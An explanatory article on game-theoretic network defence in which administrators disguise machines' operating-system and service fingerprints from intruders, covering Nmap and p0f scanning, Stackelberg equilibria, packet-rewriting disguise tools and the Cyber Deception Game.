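# Network defence games in which administrators disguise their systems from intruders

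## How intruders identify systems, and how a leader–follower game works

A network defence game is a mathematical model of a contest between the administrator of a computer network (the defender) and an intruder (the attacker). In one family of these games, the defender relies mainly on disguise. An intruder usually scans a network before attacking it, to learn what each machine runs, and the administrator can make machines give false or ambiguous answers. Researchers use game theory to choose among disguises because a competent intruder will react to them, and disguising a valuable server is of little use if the intruder can still work out which machine it is. These games belong to the wider field of defensive deception, which *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes as manipulating an attacker's beliefs so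 that the attacker acts suboptimally.

### What an intruder learns from a scan

Security practitioners call the scanning stage reconnaissance, and its standard tool is the open-source scanner Nmap. According to its manual, Nmap can find which machines are reachable, which services they offer (with the application's name and version), which operating systems they run, and what kind of firewall protects them. *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018), which treats the administrator's choice of how to answer scans as a game, states that experienced attackers spend a significant amount of time on this stage.

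The versions matter because an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, generally works only on particular versions of particular software. *Remote OS Detection*, a chapter of the Nmap handbook, describes a flaw in the Rwho network service that may be exploitable on unpatched copies of the Solaris operating system, versions 7 to 9. An intruder who finds that a machine runs Solaris 10 can rule it out as a target for that exploit. Even where the flaw is present, many exploits inject machine code that has to match the target's operating system and processor. If the code doesn't match, the service may crash, which prevents a second attempt. Version numbers are imperfect evidence of a flaw, since distributors often fix flaws without changing the number.

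Some of this information comes directly from applications, when a service sends its name and version to anyone who connects. The operating system can be identified less directly, through its TCP/IP stack, the part that builds and reads network packets. Internet protocol specifications leave many details open, and programmers have filled them in differently. A scanner infers what a machine runs from the resulting pattern of responses, which is called the machine's *fingerprint*. Three of the fields that carry the fingerprint recur throughout the literature.

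Time-to-live is a counter in each packet that every router lowers by one, so that no packet can circle for ever. Most systems start the counter at 32, 60, 64, 128 or 255, and targets rarely lie more than 20 routers away, so Nmap can guess the starting value by rounding up the arriving value. A packet that arrives with a value of 116 probably started at 128.

The TCP window size is the amount of data a machine is ready to receive before it sends an acknowledgement. Nmap's developers know of more than 80 values that at least one operating system sends, although some systems each use more than a dozen.

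TCP options are extra fields in a packet's header, such as the largest segment the machine accepts (MSS), a multiplier for the window (window scale), timestamps, and permission for selective acknowledgements (SACK). The original specification prescribes no order, so implementations arrange the options in their own ways and pad the gaps with "no operation" (NOP) bytes, which the handbook describes as a rich source of information.

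*Anti OS Fingerprinting, Revisited* (Miyamoto, 2026) reports the values below, taken from the packets that three current systems sent to open a connection. They show how the three fields combine.

| System | Initial time-to-live | Window size | Order of TCP options |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD 15.1 | 64 | 65535 | MSS, NOP, window scale, SACK, timestamps |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.9 | 64 | 64240 | MSS, SACK, timestamps, NOP, window scale |
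| Windows 11 | 128 | 64240 | MSS, NOP, window scale, NOP, NOP, SACK |

The Linux and Windows machines advertise the same window size, and the Linux and FreeBSD machines start from the same time-to-live. An intruder needs at least two of the numbers, or the order of the options, to tell all three apart.

### Active scanning and passive listening

Nmap is an *active* scanner, meaning it sends packets of its own and studies the replies. To identify an operating system, it sends up to 16 probes to open and closed ports, each designed to hit an ambiguity in the specifications. Six are connection requests sent exactly 100 milliseconds apart, which reveal how the target generates its sequence numbers and timestamps. Others are packets that no ordinary program would send, such as one that carries the flags for both opening and closing a connection, along with two more. In Miyamoto's measurements,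 FreeBSD accepted that packet as a connection request, the Linux machine ignored it, and Windows sent back a refusal.

Nmap then compares dozens of such attributes with a database of known systems and reports the best match, which can be wrong even when the system is undisguised. When Miyamoto scanned the undisguised FreeBSD machine with a recent version of Nmap, it ranked an old release of Android first, at 93%, and FreeBSD second, at 92%. These percentages are the share of comparison points that matched, not probabilities. The Windows 11 machine produced an exact match, but under a label that also covers a release of Windows 10.

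A *passive* tool sends nothing and classifies machines from existing traffic. The Nmap handbook explains that this is harder because the listener has to accept whatever communication happens to occur. The best-known example is p0f. *p0f v3* (Zalewski, 2012) reports that the tool often needs only a single connection request, and recommends it for networks where Nmap's probes "are blocked, too slow, unreliable, or would simply set off alarms". The tool also compares sources of evidence and can flag a program whose stated identity does not match the packets it sends.

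An administrator may be able to recognise Nmap's odd packets and handle them differently from other traffic. To fool a passive listener, however, the disguise has to hold in ordinary traffic, and the application and the operating system beneath it have to appear consistent with each other.

Administrators have tools that rewrite these fields. The literature on disguise games therefore distinguishes a machine's *true configuration* from its *observed configuration*. The true configuration is what the machine runs, and it determines what an attacker gains by attacking it. The observed configuration is what the machine appears to run when scanned. *Masking* means that the defender chooses a machine's observed configuration.

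### Players, payoffs and the order of moves

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff (or utility) to each player for every combination of actions. A player's *best response* is an action that yields the highest payoff given what the other player does, and there may be more than one. In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Other games are *general-sum*, and security problems are often modelled this way because a stolen database can cost its owner far more than it earns the thief. A *pure* strategy is a single action, while a *mixed* strategy assigns probabilities to several actions.

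The solution of a game depends on the order of moves as well as the payoffs. When both players move at once, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In a leader–follower game, also called a Stackelberg game after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the leader commits to a strategy first, and the follower observes it and responds. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, note that security models often cast the defender as leader because they assume that attackers observe a defence and react to it. This assumption suits masking well because the administrator configures the network before the intruder scans it.

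Committing first can be an advantage. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows why with a game in which each player has two actions. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader should play Up, which yields 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so each gets 1. If the leader instead commits to Down before the follower moves, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 2. The commitment has to be binding, because a leader who only promised Down could get 3 by switching to Up, and a follower who expected the switch would play Left.

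The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Let *p* be the probability of Up. The follower then expects *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right. To find the leader's best commitment, take the follower's actions one at a time and ask how much the leader can earn while keeping that action a best response:

- Left is a best response when *p* is at least ½. The leader earns *p*, which is at most 1.
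- Right is a best response when *p* is at most ½. The leader earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, which is at most 2.5, at *p* = ½.

The leader should therefore play each action half the time, for an average payoff of 2.5. The same procedure works for any finite two-player game of this kind. Each step is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and Conitzer notes that the solution time grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

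### Ties, and the strong Stackelberg equilibrium

The leader's payoff in that solution depends on how the follower breaks a tie. At *p* = ½ the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, and the leader gets 2.5 if the follower picks Right but only 0.5 if the follower picks Left.

The most common convention is that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. Let *x* be the leader's mixed strategy, BR(*x*) the set of the follower's best responses to it, and *u*(*x*, *y*) the leader's payoff when the follower plays *y*. For each *x*, the follower chooses the *y* in BR(*x*) that maximises *u*(*x*, *y*), and the leader commits to the *x* for which that maximum is largest. The resulting pair of strategies is a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. The *weak* version assumes that the follower breaks ties against the leader.

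It seems odd to assume that an attacker will break ties in the defender's favour, and *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) describes ties as "a fundamentally recurring situation in security games". The usual justification is that the leader can break the tie by moving slightly away from it. With *p* = 0.49, the follower strictly prefers Right, and the leader gets 2.49. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) generalised this reasoning and showed that, for almost all games, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

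The nudge protects the leader less than it seems to. At *p* = 0.49 the follower loses only 0.02 by playing Left instead of Right, but the leader loses 2 points. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that the example is typical. If the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either a pure strategy or a mixed one at which some equally good reply by the follower leaves the leader worse off. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any two replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader. As Conitzer notes, the best mixed commitment in these games also coincides with the Nash strategy, so moving first brings no extra gain.

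Another worry is that the attacker may not observe the defender's commitment. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) found that the defender can often use the same strategy either way. In games where a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of it, every strong Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy, which the defender would seem to need if the commitment is unobserved. This failed in a relatively large number of games when the attacker could strike several targets.

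Committing to a mixed strategy helps the leader only if the follower sees the probabilities but not the action drawn from them. If the follower in Conitzer's game saw the draw, the leader could never average more than 2. A scan shows the intruder the network as it is actually configured, and administrators rarely reconfigure networks, so Schlenker and colleagues allow their defender only pure strategies.

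### One NGINX server among three machines

Schlenker and colleagues give the example of a network with three machines, one running the web server NGINX and two running Apache Tomcat. The attacker has an exploit that works only on NGINX. Without any disguise, the attacker scans all three machines, finds the one running NGINX and breaks in. If the defender lies about which web server each machine runs, the attacker may have to try the exploit on every machine, which takes time and gives the defender more chances to notice.

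The original case has no payoffs, so suppose the attacker gets one attempt, and hitting the NGINX machine is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, while a miss is worth 0 to both. The defender leads by choosing what each machine appears to run, and the attacker follows by picking a target. The attacker's expected payoff depends on whether they believe the scan or are an *informed attacker*, who knows the masking scheme but not which disguised machine is which.

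| What the scan shows | Attacker who believes the scan | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 1 |
| The same uninformative answer from all three machines | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| NGINX machine as Tomcat, one Tomcat machine as NGINX | 0 | 1/2 |
| NGINX machine as Tomcat, both Tomcat machines as NGINX | 0 | 1 |

Disguise works perfectly against an attacker who believes the scan, because that attacker targets a machine the exploit cannot harm. An informed attacker can use the same disguises to narrow the search. If only one Tomcat machine is disguised as NGINX, the informed attacker rules it out and has an even chance of picking the real target from the remaining two. If both Tomcat machines are disguised as NGINX, the real target is the only machine that does not appear to be NGINX, so the disguise gives no protection against this attacker.

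Having every machine give the same answer is less effective against an attacker who believes the scan, but it remains effective when the attacker learns of it. No disguise does better against an informed attacker, who can always ignore the scan, pick a machine at random and succeed one time in three. An attacker allowed to keep trying would need two attempts on average.

### Ambiguity and false belief

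Masking can create two effects. It creates *ambiguity* when it makes machines indistinguishable, because the attacker knows that he cannot tell which machine is which, and knowing the scheme does not help. It can create a *false belief* only in an attacker who does not know what the defender is doing. An informed attacker can still guess wrong about a particular machine, but cannot be wrong on average about what a given observed configuration conceals. The effect of a disguise therefore depends partly on the attacker. When one Tomcat machine swaps appearances with the NGINX machine, the believer forms a false belief, while the informed attacker faces an ambiguity between two machines.

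A US Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists makes a similar distinction between deception that increases an enemy's uncertainty, to delay or paralyse a decision, and deception that reduces uncertainty, to lead the enemy to decide confidently and wrongly. Pawlick and colleagues borrow the biological terms *crypsis* for preventing a true belief and *mimesis* for instilling a specific false one. The term "masking" is used inconsistently. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (2019), a survey, classifies it as hiding what is real, but in the games described here a mask may also show something false.

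Masking is closely related to decoys and moving-target defence. Decoys such as honeypots are fake systems added to a network to attract attackers, whereas masking changes how the real machines look. Moving-target defence keeps changing the real configuration so that what an intruder has learned goes out of date. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* distinguishes it from deception because it spreads no false information, while Pawlick and colleagues count it as a form of deception by hiding.

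## Making one system answer as another

Games about disguise usually let the defender choose how each machine looks and assume that the machine can look that way. In practice, software has to alter the packets a machine sends without stopping ordinary users from loading web pages and logging in. Since about 2000, engineers have written such software to run either on a gateway that handles all of a network's traffic or on the machine that needs the disguise.

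### Scrubbing traffic at a gateway

The more modest aim is to make different machines look alike. Smart, Malan and Jahanian (2000), in *Defeating TCP/IP Stack Fingerprinting*, built a "fingerprint scrubber" for a gateway between a network and its only connection to the outside world. The scrubber puts TCP options into a standard order and resets unusual header flags. It trims error messages, because operating systems quote different amounts of the packet that caused the error, and it drops probes that don't belong to a properly opened connection. Each side of a TCP connection also numbers the bytes it sends, and systems choose the first number differently. To hide this difference, the scrubber adds a random amount to the outgoing numbers and subtracts the same amount from the returning acknowledgements.

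Without the scrubber, Nmap correctly identified a FreeBSD machine in the laboratory. With it, Nmap listed 14 candidate operating systems from three vendors, all of them wrong. The gateway carried 86.9 megabits per second while scrubbing and 87.1 without it, but the 100-megabit link was the bottleneck and may have hidden a small slowdown.

Scrubbing added little overhead here because Smart and colleagues reordered the TCP options instead of deleting them. Miyamoto describes a Linux router from 2008 that deleted all the options from connection requests. Inbound transfer speeds fell from 15.98 to 5.79 megabytes per second for one machine behind it, and from 12.08 to 5.87 for another. The router's designers attributed the first drop to the missing window scale option and the second to a smaller initial window.

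A scrubber creates ambiguity, since the intruder can see that the answers are uninformative. Smart and colleagues also considered making a whole network appear to run the secure operating system OpenBSD. They expected this to be harder, because the software would have to reproduce OpenBSD's quirks in enough places to be plausible.

### Imitating a chosen system

In *New project based on netfilter*, Saffroy (2000) announced IP Personality, a patch that could make a Linux machine look like "an Amiga or a Cray". The patch uses netfilter, the part of the Linux kernel that lets other code inspect and change packets. It recognises Nmap's abnormal probes and answers them as the imitated system would, without harming ordinary users.

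Altering ordinary traffic is riskier. Roualland and Saffroy (2001) warned in *IP Personality Documentation* that changing window sizes or options might break connections, and that imitating a weaker system could weaken the host. For example, some old systems chose predictable sequence numbers, which exposed their connections to attack, and a faithful imitation would copy that flaw.

They also found it hard to use a gateway to disguise the machines behind it. The gateway doesn't have the exact state of each machine's connections, and it cannot restore information that a machine has discarded. If it answered probes that those machines would ignore, it would also answer for machines that were switched off.

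*IpMorph* (Prigent, Vichot and Harrouet, 2009) places a complete TCP/IP stack between the scanner and the protected machine. The stack runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel and tracks each connection so that it can rewrite packets consistently. It is meant to show the same false identity to several tools at once, including Nmap and p0f. Slow performance was a known risk of this design. When Prigent and colleagues tried an older program called Morph, a single Nmap scan occupied a whole processor for up to several minutes, and secure log-ins took five to ten times as long to set up. They published no throughput figures for IpMorph.

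*A deception based approach for defeating OS and service fingerprinting* (Albanese, Battista and Jajodia, 2015) again works in the kernel, using Linux modules to alter outgoing packets. According to *SOFI* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025), the modules change the length field, sequence number, packet size and fragmentation field. They target the scanner SinFP3. Miyamoto reports that in Albanese and colleagues' own results, Nmap's result was "unknown", so a disguise built for one scanner may only prevent another from identifying the system.

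### A FreeBSD machine disguised as Linux or Windows

Miyamoto's report of December 2026 gives the most detailed comparison between a disguise and the system it imitates. The report revisits a modified FreeBSD kernel that the same research group published in 2001. The new version is a module of about 1,700 lines of C. An administrator can load it into FreeBSD 15.1 without changing the kernel's source code, and choose a disguise with one setting. Miyamoto rebuilt the system with the AI coding agent Claude Code, using the old patch, Nmap's fingerprints and new measurements of real machines.

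The module uses packet hooks, functions that the kernel runs on each packet as it arrives or leaves. The outbound hook rewrites header details such as the time-to-live, the window size and the order of the TCP options. The inbound hook drops or refuses abnormal probes as the imitated system would, including Nmap's packet that asks to open and close a connection at the same time.

Sequence numbers need more work, because a change to the first number affects the whole connection. Suppose FreeBSD starts a connection at 5,000 and the imitated system would have started at 9,000. The module stores the difference of 4,000, adds it to every sequence number the machine sends, and subtracts it from every acknowledgement that comes back, so FreeBSD can keep using its own numbers.

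The module therefore has to store one difference for each connection it accepts, in a table of 15,360 entries that takes about 1.9 megabytes. The hooks have access to packets but not to the kernel's record of the connection, so the module has to infer when a connection has ended. When the table is full, the module first discards entries for connections that seem to be over. It can also discard the entry for a connection that is still open but has been silent for more than five minutes, which breaks that connection.

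Miyamoto compared each disguise with a real machine, one running Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.9 and the other Windows 11. The tools were Nmap 7.98, p0f and JA4T, a format that condenses a connection request into its window size, the codes of its options in order, its largest segment size and its window scale. Each disguise received the same result as the machine it imitated:

| Tool | Linux disguise and real Red Hat machine | Windows disguise and real Windows 11 machine |
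|---|---|---|
| Nmap, IPv4 | No exact match; first guess Linux 5.4–5.10 (97%) | Exact match: Windows 10 1703 or Windows 11 21H2 |
| Nmap, IPv6 | Exact match: Linux 4.19 | Exact match: Windows Vista, 7 SP1, Server 2008 R2 or 8.1 |
| p0f, IPv4 | Linux 2.2.x–3.x | Windows NT kernel |
| JA4T, IPv4 | 64240_2-4-8-1-3_1460_7 | 64240_2-1-3-1-1-4_1460_8 |

The tools were often wrong or vague about the real machines too. For instance, neither p0f nor Nmap's IPv6 test recognised the Red Hat machine's 5.14 kernel. The tools can therefore give the same result for two different systems, so Miyamoto also compared the replies on which the results were based. Over IPv4, Nmap's fingerprint has twelve lines that don't depend on sampled numbers, and all twelve matched for each pair.

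These results are weaker evidence than they look, because Miyamoto adjusted the disguises on the same two machines until the same tools gave matching output. The match shows that the adjustment succeeded, but it is little evidence of how the disguises would fare against another tool, or beside another Windows machine with different settings. The Windows machine also had its firewall off, which is not the default. Miyamoto writes that the approach reaches "only as far as the fields I thought of".

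### Matching the tool or matching the machine

Nmap found no exact match for the real Red Hat machine, so a disguise that copied it faithfully got none either. Miyamoto then changed a single setting in the Linux disguise that controls whether each connection starts its timestamps from a different offset. This made the disguise less faithful to the real machine, but Nmap now reported an exact match with Linux 4.15–5.19, and did so on the first try in all 200 further scans.

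A defender may therefore have to choose between the two goals. The version that follows the database would give a more confident result to an intruder who only reads Nmap's label, but an intruder who has scanned a real Red Hat 9.9 machine could notice that it matches the database too closely. Miyamoto kept both versions and did not study which is better for a defender.

Timing also exposes the Windows disguise. Miyamoto sent each machine 100 connection requests from the same port and recorded how fast the initial sequence numbers grew. According to its source code, Linux computes these numbers by adding a clock that ticks every 64 nanoseconds to a secret function of the addresses and ports. The growth rates of the Linux disguise and the real machine were within 0.001% of each other. Windows' source code was not available, so Miyamoto chose a clock speed close to the one observed on the Windows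 machine.

The disguise's average rate was close to the real machine's, but it varied much less. From one request to the next, the disguise's rate stayed between 333,242 and 333,375 per second, while the real machine's varied between 276,061 and 397,826 after a first jump more than ten times as large as any later step. An observer who records the times can tell the two apart. Adding random variation to the clock might reduce this difference, but Miyamoto does not know what causes the first jump.

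Smart and colleagues had pointed to a timing test that is harder to block, in which a scanner pretends that a packet was lost and times the machine's attempts to resend it. They argued that small random delays would not hide the difference between common recovery methods and would probably slow legitimate traffic. Miyamoto's module leaves FreeBSD's retransmission timers unchanged, so this test may still work against it.

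### What the disguise costs to run

Miyamoto measured throughput, connection rate and ping time in five rounds, with and without the module. Most of the ranges overlapped. Over IPv6, the machine opened connections faster in every round under two of the disguises than it did without the module. Extra work on each packet is unlikely to speed a machine up, so other influences probably outweighed any slowdown from the module. The tests ran in a fixed order on a virtual machine that shared its hardware with other work, and Miyamoto concludes that they "neither show nor exclude an overhead".

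In direct timing, a call to one of the hooks took about 0.8 to 1.3 microseconds, of which the disguise accounted for 71 to 425 nanoseconds. These figures are uncertain, because two disguises that run the same hook code differed by up to 188 nanoseconds.

The tests also left out connections that close normally, the case most likely to strain the module. They reset each connection as soon as it opened, which frees its table entry at once, whereas a connection that closes normally keeps its entry for at least another 60 seconds. The table has 15,360 entries, so it would fill up on a server that accepts more than about 256 such connections a second. New connections would then carry FreeBSD's own sequence numbers, and that part of the disguise would fail.

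### Learned classifiers on both sides

Nmap and p0f match packets against signatures in a database, whereas a classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of values go with which system. In *Application of Tabular Transformer Architectures for Operating System Fingerprinting* (2025), Pérez-Jove, Munteanu and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, on three public datasets. These came from a university's wireless network, visits to the university's web servers, and Nmap's database. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a classifier's labels are right with what share of the true cases it finds. Each score is the better result of the two transformer designs they tried.

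| What the classifier had to identify | Wireless traffic | Web traffic | Nmap database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, such as Windows or Linux | 90.8% | 95.1% | 92.2% |
| Major version, such as Windows 10 | – | 79.3% | – |
| Minor version, such as iOS 13.5 | – | 69.8% | 75.9% |

The transformers' advantage over older methods was often small. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 95.3% for the operating system family in the web traffic, slightly better than either transformer. Versions are much harder to identify than families, even without a disguise. A defender may therefore get some ambiguity between neighbouring versions without doing anything, but passing off Linux as Windows means defeating the classifier on the family, which it identifies most reliably.

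Pérez-Jove and colleagues left modified systems to future work, and Miyamoto did not test the module against their classifiers. Both of the Pérez-Jove traffic datasets include details of the handshake that sets up encryption, which happens above the TCP/IP stack. A disguise that alters only the stack would leave those details unchanged.

Han and colleagues' program SoFi helps the defender by using *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes chosen to make a classifier err. Many such changes would make a packet invalid, so SoFi first sorts the header fields into three groups: those it must not change, such as addresses; those it may change, such as the time-to-live and window size; and those it must recalculate afterwards, such as checksums. It then estimates which changeable field most affects the classifier's output and substitutes a legal value. If the classifier is still correct,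 SoFi moves on to fields whose values depend on one another. For example, a request to open a connection must not also be a request to close it.

SoFi's altered packets fooled classifiers 91.7% of the time in passive listening and 96.2% in active scanning. OSfooler, an older tool that copies signatures from Nmap's database, did about as well in the passive test, at 92.1%, but 22.6% of its packets broke the protocol's rules, while none of SoFi's did. The defender doesn't need to know which classifier the intruder uses, because packets SoFi designed to fool one type of classifier also fooled most of the others.

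An intruder can respond by training a classifier on altered packets. When Han and colleagues tried this, SoFi still succeeded at a high rate, but it had to alter the packets more, with the measured amount of change rising from 0.18 to 0.64.

SoFi makes a classifier misidentify a system, but the defender can't choose which system the classifier reports instead. A model in which the defender assigns each machine a particular observed configuration therefore assumes more control than SoFi provides. Han and colleagues tested SoFi on their own classifiers, which distinguished only seven or eight systems, and not on Nmap or p0f. SoFi does not yet handle IPv6, error messages or the unusual combinations of flags in Nmap's probes.

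### Which disguises are feasible

A game meant to guide an administrator needs to specify which observed configurations each machine can take on and the cost of each. Judging by the tools, both depend on the pair of systems involved. Over IPv4, Miyamoto lists eight differences between FreeBSD and the Linux target, and twelve between FreeBSD and Windows. A disguise may also be possible in only one direction. The module can lower the window scale but not raise it, so it can change FreeBSD's value of 8 to Linux's 7, but a module with the same restriction on a Linux machine could not produce FreeBSD's 8.

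Some machines, such as printers and other closed appliances, may not let the administrator load new code. They depend on a gateway to disguise them, and a gateway can hide a fingerprint more easily than imitate one.

Somebody has to build each disguise and revise it when the imitated system or the scanners change, but can then reuse it on many machines. The performance loss on each disguised machine ranges from too small for Miyamoto to detect to more than half of its inbound throughput. A disguise may also reduce security if it copies a weakness or breaks connections. A fixed cost per disguised machine represents the performance loss reasonably well, but would count the development work again for every copy.

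Giving each machine a single observed configuration is also a simplification. Nmap can report a Linux disguise as an exact match while p0f identifies the same disguise as an old kernel and someone who has measured the real system finds it slightly wrong.

Other evidence can contradict the disguise. Prigent and colleagues give the example of a machine that appears to run Windows Vista but has a network address whose prefix belongs to a maker of internet telephones. Applications are a bigger problem, because Miyamoto's module changes nothing above TCP. It could make a web server's operating system look like Windows, but it could not make NGINX look like Apache Tomcat. Miyamoto notes that a host would give the module away if its kernel looked like Windows but its applications plainly did not. *TCP/IP Fingerprinting Tool* (2021), a public web page, lets anyone make this kind of comparison by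 showing visitors the system inferred from their first packet beside the one reported by their browser.

An administrator can change the name and version that an application announces, but its behaviour may still reveal the real ones. *Beyond Exploit Scanning* (2025) describes a tool that works out software versions from functions that updates have changed. The tool uses documentation and change logs to choose a sequence of probes that the server is unlikely to detect. Unlike editing an announcement, hiding a changed function can affect users, because it means altering application behaviour they may rely on.

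## Choosing disguises against an attacker who knows the scheme

Machines differ in which disguises they can take and what each disguise costs, so the defender of a whole network has to choose a combination of disguises. Schlenker and colleagues model this choice as a leader–follower game called the Cyber Deception Game. The defender first chooses the configuration that the attacker will see for each machine, and the attacker then chooses a machine to attack. The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains.

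### The parts of the game

A machine's true configuration is everything about it that matters for security, such as its operating system, services and antivirus software. Machines with the same true configuration are worth the same to the attacker. Let *n*ᵢ be the number of machines with true configuration *i*, and *v*ᵢ the value of each. A value can be negative, for example if a seemingly successful attack yields only fake data.

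Machines with the same observed configuration *j* look identical to the attacker. The feasibility matrix has the entry πᵢⱼ = 1 if the defender can make a machine with true configuration *i* appear as *j*, and 0 if not. Each disguise has a cost *c*ᵢⱼ, and the defender has a budget *B* for the whole network.

The defender's strategy is a matrix φ. Its entry φᵢⱼ is the number of machines with true configuration *i* that appear as *j*. The matrix has to meet four conditions:

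- Every entry is a whole number, zero or greater.
- The entries for each true configuration *i* add up to *n*ᵢ, so every machine gets exactly one observed configuration.
- An entry is zero wherever the disguise is infeasible (πᵢⱼ = 0).
- The total cost, the sum of φᵢⱼ*c*ᵢⱼ over all *i* and *j*, is at most *B*.

Under the second condition, an administrator can leave a machine undisguised only if they have listed its real appearance among the observed configurations.

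The budget can rule out a disguise that is technically feasible. Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues (2019), in *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games under Partial Attacker Valuation Information*, give an example with six machines and a budget of 7, where every feasible disguise costs 1 except for one that costs 5. Buying the expensive disguise would leave only 2 for the other five machines, which need at least 1 each. Spending within the budget does not reduce the defender's payoff, so the best strategy may use the whole budget for a tiny improvement.

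The attacker can't tell apart machines with the same observed configuration, so they choose an observed configuration and attack one of its machines at random. The expected gain from attacking configuration *j* is

*E*ⱼ = (Σᵢ φᵢⱼ*v*ᵢ) / (Σᵢ φᵢⱼ),

which is the average true value of the machines behind that disguise. If a disguise covers one machine worth 8 and three worth 0, attacking it yields 2 on average. An informed attacker calculates this average for every observed configuration in use and attacks the highest. The defender therefore looks for the masking that makes the highest average as low as possible.

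Schlenker and colleagues assume that the informed attacker knows the values, the feasibility matrix and the defender's strategy φ, perhaps through an insider or a leak. This assumption is cautious because an attacker who knows less cannot choose a better group of machines and may choose a worse one. If a masking limits the informed attacker to an expected gain of 6, it limits a less informed attacker to at most 6 as well. However, a defender who plans for the informed attacker may miss a chance to exploit a naive attacker's mistakes.

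### Why the defender commits to a single masking

In many security games the defender randomises, for example by sending a guard to a different part of an airport each day. Administrators rarely reconfigure a network, so Schlenker and colleagues restrict the defender to a pure strategy, here a single matrix φ. They could not directly use the standard algorithms for security games because of this restriction and because the defender has no guards to allocate.

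A static network does not by itself rule out randomisation. The administrator could choose a masking at random once and then keep it. Two different maskings can look the same from outside, since a scan doesn't show what is behind each disguise. Ruling out randomisation also relies on the assumption that the attacker learns which masking the administrator chose.

A defender restricted to pure strategies also can't break a tie by slightly adjusting a mixed strategy. Thakoor and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker breaks ties against the defender, although this assumption makes no difference in the original zero-sum game.

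### Three machines worth 10, 0 and 6

Schlenker and colleagues illustrate the game with three machines and two observed configurations. All the disguises are free.

| Machine | Operating system and web server | Value | Can appear as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linux, Tomcat | 10 | Linux with Tomcat |
| 2 | Linux, NGINX | 0 | Linux with Tomcat, or Windows with Tomcat |
| 3 | Windows, NGINX | 6 | Windows with Tomcat |

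If the attacker could see the true configurations, they would attack machine 1 and gain 10. With masking, machines 1 and 3 can each have only one appearance, so the defender chooses only how machine 2 looks.

| Machine 2 appears as | Average value behind "Linux with Tomcat" | Average value behind "Windows with Tomcat" | Attacker's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux with Tomcat | (10 + 0)/2 = 5 | 6 | 6 |
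| Windows with Tomcat | 10 | (0 + 6)/2 = 3 | 10 |

The defender should make machine 2 look like machine 1, which lowers the attacker's gain from 10 to 6. Machine 1 keeps its real operating system and web server. It is safer because machine 2, which is worthless, now looks the same, so an attacker who targeted the pair would have only an even chance of hitting machine 1. The attacker does better by attacking machine 3, which they can identify with certainty despite its false web server. The masking therefore protects machine 1 without giving the informed attacker any false belief.

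### The average value is a floor

The average value of the three machines is 16/3, or about 5.33. No masking of these machines could keep the informed attacker below that average, even if every disguise were feasible. Schlenker and colleagues prove the same for any network in the game.

Let *E*\* be the highest average behind any disguise, which is what the attacker gains, and let *m*ⱼ be the number of machines that appear as *j*. The proof has three steps:

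1. Since *E*\* is the highest average, *E*\* ≥ *E*ⱼ for every disguise *j* in use. Multiplying both sides by *m*ⱼ gives *m*ⱼ*E*\* ≥ *m*ⱼ*E*ⱼ, and the right-hand side is the total value of the machines behind *j*.
2. Add these inequalities over all the disguises. Each machine is behind exactly one disguise, so the left-hand side becomes the number of machines times *E*\*, and the right-hand side becomes the total value of the network.
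3. Divide by the number of machines. The result is that *E*\* is at least the average value of a machine.

A masking reaches this floor only if the machines behind each disguise in use have the same average value. The simplest way to achieve this is to give all the machines the same disguise, which is therefore optimal whenever it is feasible and within the budget. The defender can check this quickly by trying each observed configuration. Other maskings can also be optimal. If the machines were worth 10, 0 and 5, giving the first two one disguise and the third another would also produce an average of 5 behind each.

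The floor also indicates which networks benefit from masking. If one machine is worth 100 and 99 others are worth nothing, a shared disguise reduces the attacker's expected gain from 100 to 1. If all 100 machines are equally valuable, masking does not reduce an informed attacker's expected gain.

The defender can lower the floor by changing which machines the attacker can choose from. In *Game Theoretic Deception and Threat Screening for Cyber Security* (2018), a doctoral thesis that extends the paper, Schlenker notes that the game can include honeypots as additional machines and leave hidden machines out of the calculation. Adding a worthless decoy to the example would reduce the average from 16/3 to 4. Hiding machine 1 and making machines 2 and 3 look alike would limit the attacker to 3. However, many machines can't be hidden because they have to answer requests from outside users.

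Administrators also often can't give every machine the same disguise. Schlenker describes four web servers, two running Windows Server 2012 and two running Linux, with three versions of Apache among them. If the administrator's tools can disguise Windows Server 2012 only as Windows Server 2008, and can't make Linux look like Windows, the four servers can't all look the same. The administrator can still make the two Windows servers look identical to each other, and the two Linux servers identical to each other. The informed attacker can choose the more valuable pair but can't distinguish the servers within it.

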